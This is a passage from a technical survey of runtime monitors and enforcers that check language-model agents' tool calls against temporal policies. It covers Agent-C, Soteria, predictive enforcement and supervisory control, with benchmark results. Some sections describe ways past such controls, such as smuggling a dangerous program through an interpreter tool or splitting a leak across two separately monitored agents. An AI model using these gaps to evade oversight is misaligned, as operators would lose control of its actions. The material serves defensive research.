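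A monitor that rewrites but does not call a solver is less reliable. After o, r, it is left with "eventually m, and never m", which rewriting does not reduce to "false" as long as the agent sends no message. The monitor therefore reports a violation only when the agent proposes m, as the late enforcer in the previous section does.

In their work on safety properties, Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains the whole explanation of why the rule fails. The prefix o, r, m is informative because the r and the m that follows it show the violation. The prefix o, r is bad but not informative, because the explanation depends on what can happen later. A monitor that simplifies its formulas only by removing "true" and "false" reaches "false" exactly at the informative prefixes.

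Kupferman and Vardi showed that checking a design before use does not require an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety property. The automaton only has to recognise at least one bad prefix of each violating execution, which can make it exponentially smaller. This is enough to show that a violation exists, but an enforcer has to recognise the earliest bad prefix.

A simplifier could catch the contradiction in the example by treating "never m" as "not eventually m" and checking whether the formula contains both a statement and its negation. This check would miss the contradiction if rule 1 forbade telephone calls (c) as well as messages. The remainder would then contain "eventually m" and "never (m or c)", and neither is literally the negation of the other.

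TRAC, a monitor for language-model agents, rewrites the policy without testing whether it can still be satisfied. Alamdari and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge that it can therefore miss violations, but they cite other researchers' argument that such cases "seldom occur in real specifications". This may well be true of single rules, since few people write a rule that contradicts itself after some events. The argument is less convincing for a policy that combines many rules, because two sensible rules can easily conflict.

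Each progression step is fast, but it can double the length of the formula, so after n steps the formula may be 2ⁿ times as long. Testing satisfiability can then take memory that is exponential in the length of the session. In practice the same remainders tend to recur, as P does after o, m in the table, so a monitor can store the solver's answers and reuse them. With suitable simplification there are only finitely many remainders, and each corresponds to a state of the automaton. Progression with stored answers therefore builds the automaton piece by piece, and only the part that the session visits.

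### Finding the rules that conflict

Companies that monitor business processes often have dozens of rules for one process, so conflicts between rules are a practical concern. Many write their rules in Declare, a language with a fixed set of templates. Rule 2 uses the "response" template, which means that whenever one event occurs, another must occur later. Rule 1 fits the "not succession" template, which means that one event must never follow another.

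Separate monitors miss the conflict because it appears only in the combined automaton. An automaton for rule 1 alone has three states: no record read, record read, and rule broken. One for rule 2 alone has two: no complaint open and complaint open. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of these, and D is the pair "record read, complaint open". D is dead even though both of its component states are live in their own automata.

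To make such conflicts visible, Maggi and colleagues store each rule's own verdict in every state of the combined automaton. When the combined verdict changes to "permanently violated" but no individual verdict does, the monitor can report a conflict instead of a broken rule. Plain minimisation would merge D and V, but the stored verdicts keep them separate.

An operator also needs to know which rules are involved. Suppose there is a third rule, that the agent must log in before it does anything else, and the agent has logged in, opened a complaint and now wants to read a record. A program can drop one rule at a time and test again:

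- Without the login rule there is still no permitted completion, so this rule has nothing to do with the conflict, and the program leaves it out for good.
- Without rule 1 the agent could answer the complaint after reading the record, so the program puts rule 1 back.
- Without rule 2 the agent could leave the complaint unanswered, so the program puts rule 2 back.

The remaining rules form a conflicting set, as Maggi and colleagues define it. The procedure takes n tests for n rules and finds only one such set, though there may be others.

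Progression makes these tests easy to run because the monitor can keep a separate remainder for every rule. Winkler and colleagues count it as an advantage that the monitor can then report a verdict on each rule separately, which is hard to do with one large automaton. In a conflict, none of these verdicts is "permanently violated", so the monitor still has to test the rules in combination.

One advantage of the automaton is that the backward search lists every dead state before the first session starts. The employer could see from the list that an agent that has read a record can take no new complaints for the rest of the session. The employer might not want this, and could allow a standard acknowledgement after the agent reads a record. With a monitor based on progression, the employer would find the problem only when an agent ran into it.

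### Large sets of rules

Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods, and a combination of them, on rules without numbers. The combined monitor starts with progression while a second thread builds the automaton, then switches to the automaton once it is ready. Each method had 180 seconds to process a whole trace, and their verdicts never differed.

One set of tests came from event logs of real business processes. A program extracted Declare rules from each log, joined them into one formula, and checked this formula against up to 100 traces from the same log, for a total of 3,637 pairs of formula and trace:

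| Method | Pairs processed in time | Median time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| automaton (faster of two construction tools) | 2,621 | 0.01 seconds |
| progression | 3,535 | 0.19 seconds |
| both in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 seconds |

The automaton is much faster when the program can build it, but for more than a quarter of the pairs the program did not finish in time. Nearly all of these failures happened during construction, before the monitor had processed any of the trace.

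The other set had 4,471 pairs and used formulas from a competition for programs that generate controllers from specifications. These formulas were larger, with an average of 50 different basic statements compared with 7 for the process logs, and every trace had 500 steps. Progression handled 3,710 pairs, including more than 900 that one of the automaton tools could not handle. But that tool handled more than 750 pairs on which progression ran out of time. Progression was clearly better for formulas above a size of about 1,000, or about 80 basic statements.

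Whenever the automaton succeeded and progression timed out, the final verdict was permanent ("permanently satisfied" or "permanently violated"). Winkler and colleagues suspect that the solver causes these timeouts, because proving that no suitable trace exists is harder for it than finding one. This is a problem for using progression to refuse steps, since an enforcer needs such a proof before it can refuse one. The good results on process logs may therefore somewhat overstate how well progression would work in an enforcer, as the rules came from the same logs as the traces and most traces probably complied with them.

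For an agent with a fixed policy, the time limit also makes the automaton look worse than it is. A company that runs thousands of sessions under the same rules builds the automaton only once and can let the construction run overnight. A policy with ten or twenty simple rules is probably small enough for this. Progression is more attractive when a policy has many rules or they change often, since a company can add a rule without rebuilding anything.

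### Amounts and other numbers

So far the support agent's actions have carried no data, but real tool calls contain amounts, dates and customer numbers. Suppose the company owes a customer €20, and its rules require that the total refunded, t, be exactly €20 at some point and never go down. If the agent's first refund is €30, it has completed a bad prefix, because the total could then reach €20 only by going down.

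Suppose a policy requires that t never go down and eventually be 20. Once t is 30, the policy can no longer be satisfied, but an ordinary automaton does not detect this. It treats "t is 20" and "t has not gone down" as unrelated labels, so it still has an arrow to an accepting state for a step with both labels, although no such step is possible. The automaton method needs an additional structure that tracks which values are still possible, and this structure can be infinite. With progression, the monitor substitutes the actual value of t into the formula. The remaining formula requires that t be at least 30, never go down and eventually be 20, and a solver that supports arithmetic can determine that this is impossible.

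But no solver can answer every question of this kind. If rules can link the numbers at one step to those at the next, as in "x at the next step is x + 1", they can describe a computer whose memory is two counters, which can run any program, though very slowly. If the policy also requires the program to halt eventually, a permitted completion exists exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. The problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no monitor can give the right verdict for every policy with arithmetic.

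A policy is safe from this if its rules use only certain comparisons. Winkler and colleagues prove that progression always reaches a verdict in two such cases:

- The rules compare rational numbers with each other or with fixed values, by "equal", "not equal", "less than" or "at most", and do no addition. The refund example belongs here.
- The rules check whether whole numbers are equal, compare them with fixed values, or compare their remainders after division, as in "every third order".

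They also prove it for some rules that use addition. If a policy contains only obligations of the form "x must hold until y happens", only x has to stay within the permitted comparisons, and y can contain sums. For another class, in which values depend on earlier ones in a bounded way, the automaton method always finishes, but it is not known whether progression does.

Undecidability does not prevent enforcement when the policy contains only prohibitions and the agent may stop at any time, because the enforcer does not have to look ahead. For example, to enforce a limit of €100 on refunds per session, it adds up the refunds so far and refuses any refund that would bring the total above the limit. Enforcement is harder when an obligation depends on sums that future steps will change.

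In tests with numerical rules, progression processed 32 of 36 pairs of formula and trace, against 19 for the automaton method and 10 for an older tool based on the same idea. It solved every problem the others solved, in 28% of the automaton method's time on average. The sample is small because Winkler and colleagues knew of no standard collection and had to gather examples from earlier papers and tools.

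### A solver inside the agent's own loop

Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, runs a constraint solver while a language model writes its tool calls. A developer writes rules such as "the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order". Agent-C translates the rules and the session so far into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a widely used solver.

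With an open-weight model, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing. The model generates a tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and lets the model try again. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders this much control over their models, so with those models Agent-C has to wait for the whole call and prompt the model again if the call breaks a rule. If the model produces no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

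Agent-C allows a proposed call only if a solver can fill in later events so that the whole trace satisfies the rules. In the formal definition, the formula fixes the events up to and including the proposed call, leaves all later events open, and requires the session to end at some point. The paper's introduction says only that Agent-C checks whether the call, added to the trace so far, would keep the agent compliant, which sounds like a check of the prefix alone.

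Agent-C should refuse the read in the support example. Its language can express rule 2 as "after o, there must be an m" and rule 1 as "there must be no sequence r, m". Once the trace begins with o, r, the solver cannot add the m that rule 2 requires without breaking rule 1. The language can also require the reply to go to the customer who complained, which the five-state automaton cannot express because it does not distinguish between customers.

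This flexibility means the solver may fail to reach an answer. Kamath and colleagues give it two minutes. Their algorithm accepts a call only if the solver returns a positive answer, so it refuses the call on a timeout. The agent then stays within the rules but may lose a harmless step.

Agent-C cannot make an agent meet its obligations either. If the model tries to finish while a complaint is still open, the solver finds that the session may not end there, and Agent-C ends it in an error state. The paper's guarantee of compliance covers only sessions that end normally.

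Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

| Model | Domain | Sessions within the rules, no enforcement | Tasks completed within the rules, no enforcement | The same with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
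| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every session with Agent-C stayed within the rules, as expected if the experimenters judged the sessions by the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces. The gains in completed tasks are more informative. They are large for the open-weight Qwen3 model and modest for the two stronger models. The paper's abstract reports averages for GPT-5 that do not follow from these results under any single weighting of the two domains, and the survey by Dantas and colleagues repeats them.

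AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, did worse than Agent-C in most comparisons but slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where it scored 38.7%. Agent-C took about eight minutes per task, 44% longer than the roughly five and a half minutes the same model took without enforcement.

Regenerating the call seems worthwhile. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the version that backtracks while the model is writing completed 42.1% of the retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for the version that prompts the model again. The backtracking version also used up to 54% fewer output tokens.

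None of this shows whether testing completions helped. The benchmark rules printed in the paper are all preconditions, such as identifying the customer before looking up an order, or obtaining the customer's consent before cancelling one. Each rule prohibits a call until its condition is met, so a plain check of the prefix would have refused the same calls without considering later steps. To measure the value of looking ahead, an experiment would need tasks with obligations that an earlier step can make impossible to meet.

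Even where such obligations exist, the solver may fill in later events with any calls the rules allow, whether or not the tools could carry them out. If the mail server is down for the day, Agent-C will still count m as a way to answer a complaint, so it will let the agent open a complaint that the agent cannot answer.

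## How does knowledge of the agent and its tools change the verdict?

An enforcer needs a system model to recognise that the support agent cannot answer a complaint while the mail server is down. This model is a set M of the sessions that can occur, given what the agent and its tools can do.

The test for a bad prefix then changes in one respect. The enforcer considers only the completions that M allows, meaning those t for which the whole session st is in M, and reaches one of three verdicts:

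- "violated" if all of them break the policy;
- "satisfied" if all of them comply;
- "inconclusive" if some comply and others do not.

Researchers call these verdicts predictive. If M contains every sequence of actions, "violated" means the same as "bad prefix". Removing sessions from M can make an inconclusive verdict conclusive but not the reverse, as long as at least one completion of the prefix remains, so knowledge of the system can produce conclusive verdicts earlier. When the mail server is down, M contains no session with an m, so the verdict on o is already "violated".

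### Sessions outside the model

Suppose someone repairs the mail server at noon without updating M, and the agent sends its message. No session in M begins with o, m, so "all completions that M allows break the policy" and "all completions that M allows comply" are both vacuously true, because there are no completions to contradict either one. A monitor would report whichever verdict it tested for first, and that verdict would be meaningless.

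Predictive Varanus, the rover monitor that Ferrando and colleagues built, avoids this by comparing each event with the model before it predicts anything. If the model does not allow the event, the monitor returns a fourth verdict, "rejected", which means that the assumptions behind the prediction no longer hold, not that the rover has broken the monitored rule. An enforcer for an agent could then return to the test without M, which assumes nothing about the system.

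A run can also have no continuation because it has ended properly. Ferrando and colleagues define their verdicts over infinite continuations, so a finished mission would have none. They therefore add an artificial "skip" event that repeats forever after the final state. Agent sessions don't need this event, because stopping counts as a completion.

The rover's model already existed from the design stage, in a notation called CSP that describes which events a system can perform and in what order. Ferrando and colleagues tested three properties over 27 runs and counted how many events passed between the monitor's verdict and the event that would have settled the matter anyway:

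| Run | Property | Verdict | Events gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal mission | the rover visits all five waypoints | satisfied | 8 |
| normal mission | the rover completes its mission | satisfied | 0 |
| high radiation, then abort | the rover completes its mission | violated | 2 |
| high radiation, then abort | high radiation leads to an abort | satisfied | 1 |
| high radiation, rover carries on | the rover completes its mission | rejected | 0 |

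How much earlier the verdict comes depends on how long the system keeps running after its outcome becomes inevitable. In artificial tests where 20 forced events followed the decisive one, the verdict came 21 events early, a direct result of how the tests were built.

On the rover, monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event, nearly all of it for prediction. On artificial models with many connections between states, prediction time rose from about 8 milliseconds per event with 50 states to about 700 with 200 states, which also required six and a half minutes of preparation. An enforcer could avoid most of the delay during a session by working out the verdict for every state beforehand, as in the backward search for dead states. Predictive Varanus only reports its verdicts, and Ferrando and colleagues leave enforcement to future work.

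### Facts about tools and habits of agents

The rover's model includes the rover's own decisions, such as turning back after a high reading. Including them is reasonable for a monitor that only observes, but it can mislead an enforcer.

Suppose the support agent always reads a confidential record (r) before it answers a complaint. If M contains only sessions of this kind, the verdict on o is "violated", because every m comes after an r. But the enforcer can let the agent open the complaint and then refuse the read, and the agent may well answer the customer without reading the record. M leaves out such sessions because it covers only what the agent does when nothing stops it. The agent's habits therefore help estimate how likely a violation is, but they don't make one unavoidable.

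Facts about tools and surroundings are safer to use. *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification* (Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must never be away from its charging room with less than 5% battery. The monitor has a map of the four rooms and assumes the battery loses at least 3% at every step. If the robot is in the room farthest from the charger with less than 8% left, it will be below 5% before it can get back. The monitor can work this out before the robot enters a room and warn the planning software against going in.

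The robot's rule is a pure prohibition, but stopping does not help because the battery drains even when the robot stands still. Without the assumption about the battery, the monitor could report the error only after it had happened.

### What happens when the model is wrong

An over-broad model contains every session that can occur and some that cannot. If all completions in such a model break the policy, then all the real ones do too, so the enforcer never refuses a step wrongly. But an impossible completion that complies with the policy can keep the verdict inconclusive, and the enforcer then allows a step after which every real completion breaks the policy. This happens when M still includes replies on a day when the mail server is down.

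Hipler and colleagues deliberately accept errors of this kind. When rules involve numbers, no program can always compute the exact verdict, so their monitor reports a set of possible verdicts that always contains the right one but may also include wrong ones.

A model that omits real behaviour causes the opposite error. Suppose the company gives the support agent a new tool, d, which deletes the confidential record from the agent's memory, and changes rule 1 so that an agent that has read a record may not send an outside message until it has deleted the record. The rule now permits the session o, r, d, m, in which the agent opens a complaint, reads the record, notes what it may tell the customer, deletes the record and replies.

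In the automaton for the policy, d leads from D, the state "complaint open and record read", back to O, the state "complaint open". D is therefore no longer dead, and the enforcer should allow r after o. If M does not contain d, the enforcer still treats D as dead and wrongly refuses the read. It also wrongly refuses a new complaint after the agent has read a record. Whether the enforcer's decision on r after o is right depends on both the tool and the model:

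| | The deletion tool works | The deletion tool is out of service |
|---|---|---|
| M includes d | allows r: correct | allows r: the agent cannot finish within the policy |
| M omits d | refuses r: **over-blocking** | refuses r: correct |

A conformance check like the one in Predictive Varanus would expose the omission as soon as an agent called d, for instance after reading a record with no open complaint. Until then, the refusals look correct in the log because the agents never reach the point where they would have used the tool.

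The enforcer can make a worse error if d does not work as described. If the record's text stays in the language model's working context, or the agent's note contains confidential details, the enforcer will allow a message that leaks confidential information. No look-ahead can detect this, because the prediction depends on the tool's description being accurate.

No inexact model M of the agent and its tools prevents both over-blocking and dead ends. To avoid over-blocking, M must include every completion that might be possible, but to avoid dead ends, it must include only completions that are certainly possible. A company could keep a broad model and a narrow one, and ask a person to decide when only the broad model contains a permitted completion.

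### Using foresight to release steps sooner

Some enforcers hold a step back instead of refusing it, and release it once the policy is satisfied. For these enforcers, a model mainly shortens the wait. In *Predictive Runtime Enforcement* (2016), Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues describe such an enforcer for a policy φ and a model ψ, which contains all the sequences of events that the program may produce. The enforcer must meet four requirements:

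- **Soundness:** if the complete input is in ψ, the output is either empty or satisfies φ.
- **Transparency:** the output is always a beginning of the input, so the enforcer never inserts, drops or reorders events. If the input already satisfies φ, the output equals the input.
- **Monotonicity:** further input can only add to the output, because the enforcer cannot take back what it has released.
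- **Urgency:** the enforcer releases everything it holds as soon as φ is satisfied, or as soon as every continuation in ψ is bound to satisfy φ at some point.

In the example, a program writes text to a file one character at a time. The text must consist of letters from a to c followed by a closing sign, either "!" or "?". The program writes "abc!". The table shows what has reached the file after each character without a model, with Model A and with Model B. Model A contains only texts of three letters followed by "!". Model B also contains texts whose second and third letters are both a, and these may never get a closing sign.

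| Input so far | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | a | nothing |
| ab | nothing | ab | ab |
| abc | nothing | abc | abc |
| abc! | abc! | abc! | abc! |

Without a model, the enforcer holds everything until the closing sign arrives. With model A, it holds nothing, because a closing sign is certain to follow. With model B, it waits for the second letter, because a closing sign is certain once that letter is b.

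For an agent, holding a step back can be as bad as refusing it. Most agents wait for the result of one tool call before they make the next. If the enforcer holds o until the reply arrives, the agent waits for o, the reply never comes, and the session is stuck. Pinisetty and colleagues mention this deadlock for the rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, which has the same form as rule 2. Suppose the company's own software sends a standard reply to every open complaint before it closes a session, and blocks access to confidential records while a complaint is open. A reply is then certain to follow, so the enforcer can release o at once. Schneider's mechanism has no information about future steps, so it has to refuse o here.

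Pinisetty and colleagues point out that a model gives this kind of enforcer no advantage if the policy consists only of prohibitions. Every permitted step then leaves the output within the policy, so the enforcer has no reason to hold that step.

Errors in the model have the reverse effect under the urgency rule. An over-broad ψ makes the enforcer hold steps longer than necessary, while a ψ that omits real behaviour makes it release steps too soon. If the standard reply sometimes fails and ψ omits those failures, the enforcer will release a complaint that nobody answers. The effect reverses because the urgency rule allows early release only if *all* completions comply, and extra sessions in the model can only add exceptions. An enforcer that refuses bad prefixes needs *at least one* compliant completion to allow a step, and extra sessions can only add more of those.

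The method is fast during a session because a program computes beforehand, for each pair of a policy state and a model state, whether release is safe. Each event then takes only a lookup. Pinisetty and colleagues proved their results in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A 2017 version of the work, also called *Predictive runtime enforcement*, discusses an extension to rules with time limits.

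### Agents that submit a plan

Language-model agents rarely come with a complete model of their behaviour, but they can declare what they intend to do. Soteria, the system that He and colleagues describe, requires a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps, each with at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which step comes next. Every tool has a contract that specifies what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards.

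A verification program then checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every path through it complies with the policy. If a check fails, the language model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. For the support agent, the plan o, r, m would fail and o, m, r would pass.

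However, the language model that carries out the plan receives the remaining steps only as guidance and can call any tool. Before each call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the calls already made and tests whether the resulting sequence breaks a prohibition. It tests obligations only when the task is finished. If the agent departs from the plan and tries to read a record while a complaint is open, the monitor allows the call because the sequence o, r breaks no prohibition yet.

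Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls available at the current point in a fully verified plan. This mode would block the read, but it also blocks harmless calls outside the plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, and strict mode blocks the lookup because the cancellation plan has no step for it.

Both modes abort the session if a tool's result contradicts its contract, because the verification assumed that the contract held. This abort plays the same role as the "rejected" verdict in Predictive Varanus.

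He and colleagues compared the flexible mode with an unprotected agent and three other guard systems on 207 tasks. No session with Soteria broke a rule. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench:

| Language model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
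| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

Looking ahead probably explains only part of this. He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Adding the monitor, which does not look ahead, raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 50% to 60% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38% to 62%. Having any plan also seems to help, because a hesitant agent can use it to decide when to act. On the retail tasks, unprotected Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and often passed the customer to a human instead.

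The smallest airline gain, for GPT-5.4-mini, is also uncertain. Over five runs with only three repair attempts per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A third benchmark, Toolathlon, includes a real obligation: after writing a file, the agent must read it back. Soteria met it in every session. But an agent can nearly always read a file it has just written, so this obligation hardly tests whether the system avoids dead ends.

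### Checking each new subgoal

An agent that works for hours will change its first plan. It splits the task into subgoals, replaces those that fail and delegates some to other agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an enforcer that checks every such change before it takes effect.

The user first approves a contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the available resources, the obligations and the conditions for finishing. For each new subgoal, the agent must submit every sequence of actions it might use. The checker allows the subgoal only if every sequence stays within the contract, drops no obligation and ends with the larger goal achieved. The checker then checks each action again before the agent runs it, and refuses any action that is not in the approved sequences.

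Before the agent pursues several subgoals at once, the checker examines every order in which their steps could occur. Suppose the support agent has one subgoal to open and answer a complaint (o, m) and another to read a record (r). The steps can interleave in three ways: r, o, m; o, r, m; and o, m, r. Rule 1 forbids the first two, so the checker denies the combination. If the agent declares that r must come last, only o, m, r remains, and the checker allows it. If the agent then tried to read the record straight after o, the checker would refuse, because m comes next in the approved sequence.

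The number of orders grows quickly. For m subgoals with ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ steps, it can reach

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × … × ℓₘ!).

Zhu and Wang's program accepts at most 256 sequences for a combined goal. Two subgoals of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, which is within the limit, but two of six steps each can interleave in 924. Above the limit, the program returns "indeterminate", which also blocks the change, so the agent has to decide more of the order in advance.

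This checker requires *all* declared sequences to comply, so a declaration that is too broad makes it block too much. Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, no approved action breaks the contract's prohibitions or produces a forbidden state, and that the required end conditions hold if the agent closes the whole task. They do not guarantee that the agent will close it. They assume, among other things, that every relevant action passes through the enforcer, that the description of the tools is correct, and that nothing changes unnoticed between a check and the action. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, earlier approvals lapse and the agent must apply again.

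Zhu and Wang tested the program on 48 pairs of scripted workflows. In each pair, one version stayed within the task and the other drifted from it. All 48 on-task versions finished. The program stopped all 48 drifting versions before they could complete, 38 of them before any protected action had run. A simple list of permitted actions let 33 of the drifting versions reach a forbidden state.

A checker that considers the full history and all declared continuations, but ignores the rest of the contract, also prevented every forbidden state. However, it let 11 drifting workflows through: five used resources outside the task, five had out-of-date approval, and one involved an agent that had not declared how its subgoals would combine. Looking ahead over sequences was therefore enough to prevent the forbidden states, and the additional checks caught other kinds of overreach. No language model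 took part, so the tests show that the program works as designed, but not whether real agents can describe their subgoals accurately enough to use it.

### Limits on what anyone can decide in advance

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. The paper's central example is an agent that runs a program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether the agent will run q requires predicting whether p finishes, which is Turing's halting problem.

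An enforcer can work without this prediction by letting p run for as long as it takes and refusing q if the agent requests it. Then q never runs, even though nobody can predict whether the agent would have tried to run it.

The enforcer must recognise q, and Franco and Gershenson show that this has limits too. They count a program as dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous program, however it is written. No guardrail can block all such programs and nothing else. A guardrail can block them all if it also blocks some harmless programs, for instance by permitting only a short list of tools. But if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs any code it receives, the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data.

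As long as m is the support agent's only way to send an outside message, the enforcer can recognise such a message by the tool's name. If the agent also has a Python interpreter with internet access, a script can send the message, and no checker can always determine from the code whether it will. The company can run the interpreter without a network connection, so that every outside message still has to go through m and the enforcer doesn't need to analyse the script.

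Looking ahead also remains possible despite the result. The backward search for dead states examines the policy and the events that the tools make possible, so it does not need to predict the agent's choices. The problem becomes undecidable again only if a permitted completion depends on what some program computes. Suppose the agent may answer a complaint only with a refund amount that a script calculates, and nobody knows whether the script will finish. The enforcer can use an over-broad model in which the script may return any amount or none. It will then never wrongly refuse a step, but it may let the agent open a complaint that the agent can never answer.

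Real agents have limited memory and running time, and Franco and Gershenson show that these limits make the question decidable, provided that a program can recognise a dangerous request. But the question is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. A tester who can only observe how the agent reacts may have to try every possible context. For a context of ten single-digit entries, that means more than ten billion cases. An enforcer with a finite automaton avoids this search because the automaton does not contain the agent's context, but the automaton can become very large.

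Franco and Gershenson conclude that nobody can verify all agents completely, not that safe agents are impossible. They also find that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, which is a bigger problem for enforcement. One support agent could read a confidential record and pass its contents to a second agent, which then writes to someone outside the company. Each session complies with rule 1, so two separate enforcers would allow both. A single enforcer that monitors both sessions and the message between them could treat them as one trace and block the outside message, but this is difficult to arrange if the agents belong to different companies.

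## What if other people, systems or deadlines decide some of the next steps?

In the support example, the agent has so far opened the complaints itself. Suppose instead that customers can open them through a web form at any time during the session. If the agent reads a confidential record (r) and a complaint (o) then arrives, rule 2 requires an outside message (m) and rule 1 forbids one, so the session can only end in a policy violation.

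An enforcer that tests for bad prefixes allows the read. The prefix r is not bad, because the agent could stop there and comply with both rules. The prefix r, o is bad, but the customer takes step o, and the enforcer cannot refuse a customer's steps.

The enforcer therefore has to distinguish controllable actions, which it can prevent, from uncontrollable events, which it can only observe. Controllable actions include any tool call the agent proposes, while uncontrollable events include a customer's complaint, a supervisor's decision, a tool's result or the passing of an hour. The company can either let the agent read the record and accept that some sessions will go wrong, or have the enforcer refuse every step after which other people could make a violation unavoidable.

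### Working backwards from events that nobody can refuse

For the stricter option, a program extends the backward search for dead states. It builds up a set B of states that the session must never enter:

1. Put all dead states into B.
2. Add every state from which an uncontrollable event leads into B.
3. Add every state from which the session cannot reach an accepting state without passing through B.
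4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither adds anything.

During the session, the enforcer refuses every controllable action that leads into B. For the support agent, r and m are controllable and o is not:

| State | Situation | In B? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | complaint open and record read | yes | dead |
| V | agent has sent a message after reading a record | yes | dead |
| R | record read, no complaint open | **yes** | a new complaint leads to D |
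| O | complaint open, no record read | no | the agent can send m and return to S |
| S | no complaint open, no record read | no | accepting, and a new complaint leads only to O |

R was a good state as long as the agent opened the complaints. Now it belongs to B, so the enforcer refuses r in S as well as in O, and therefore refuses every read. If a complaint arrives after the read in one session out of a hundred, the enforcer refuses 99 harmless reads for each violation it prevents. The computation doesn't use this frequency, so the enforcer would do the same if it were one in a million.

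What the enforcer can allow depends on what the tools can do. With the deletion tool from the previous section, D is no longer dead, so R drops out of B and the enforcer can allow every read.

But if a customer can complain and hang up a second later, and hanging up ends the session, the complaint may stay unanswered whatever the agent does. O therefore belongs to B, and so does S, because a new complaint leads from S to O. When the starting state is in B, no enforcer that only refuses steps can guarantee the policy. The company would have to change the rule, for instance by giving the agent a day to reply after the customer hangs up.

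### Supervisory control

The method comes from control engineering. Around 1980, control theory dealt mostly with processes described by differential equations, according to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018). Factories, traffic and databases change in discrete steps instead, and engineers had no general way to derive controllers for them. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham proposed a method that divides events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A program called a supervisor watches the events and disables some of the controllable ones.

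Among the uncontrollable events that Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, list are a machine breaking down and a network losing a packet. Their central definition concerns a set K of sessions that someone would like to allow:

**K is controllable if, whenever w is the beginning of a session in K and an uncontrollable event u can follow w, then wu is also the beginning of a session in K.**

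The set of all sessions that the support policy permits fails this test because it contains r, and a complaint (o) can follow r, but no permitted session begins with r, o. The set of permitted sessions without any read passes the test.

A supervisor could often keep the system within the rules by disabling everything, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the *maximally permissive* supervisor, the one that leaves the system as much freedom as the rules allow. A single best one exists because combining controllable sets gives another controllable set. If w is the beginning of a session in either of two controllable sets, that set also covers w followed by u, and so does the combined set. Combining all the controllable sets within the policy therefore gives the largest one. A program can find it in at most as many rounds as the number of states in the system's automaton times the number in the policy's.

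They also wanted the supervisor to be *nonblocking*, meaning the system can always complete its task. Step 3 of the procedure ensures this, and their example shows why it is needed. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, with separate one-way doors for each animal. The supervisor can close every door except one, which the cat can always use to walk between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to get home, the cat to room 2 and the mouse to room 4.

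Suppose the cat is in room 0 and the mouse in room 3. The supervisor can keep them apart by closing the doors around them, but then neither animal can ever move again. The mouse's only way out leads to room 0. The cat can go only to room 3 or to room 1, from which it can reach the mouse through the door that nobody can close. The supervisor therefore has to prevent this position too. It locks the mouse in room 4 as soon as the cat leaves home, and the cat in room 2 as soon as the mouse does.

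"Nonblocking" means only that there is some way to finish, even if it depends on other people. If every outside message needs a supervisor's approval, a session with an open complaint is nonblocking because the supervisor might approve the reply. A company that wants the agent to be able to finish even if the supervisor never answers needs a stricter test. If customers can open complaints, the policy would fail that test from the start.

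Supervisors for separate rules can also block each other. Ramadge and Wonham call two sets of sessions nonconflicting if every beginning found in both sets can be continued to a complete session that is also in both. The support agent's two rules fail this test for the beginning o, r, so a separate supervisor for each rule would not be enough.

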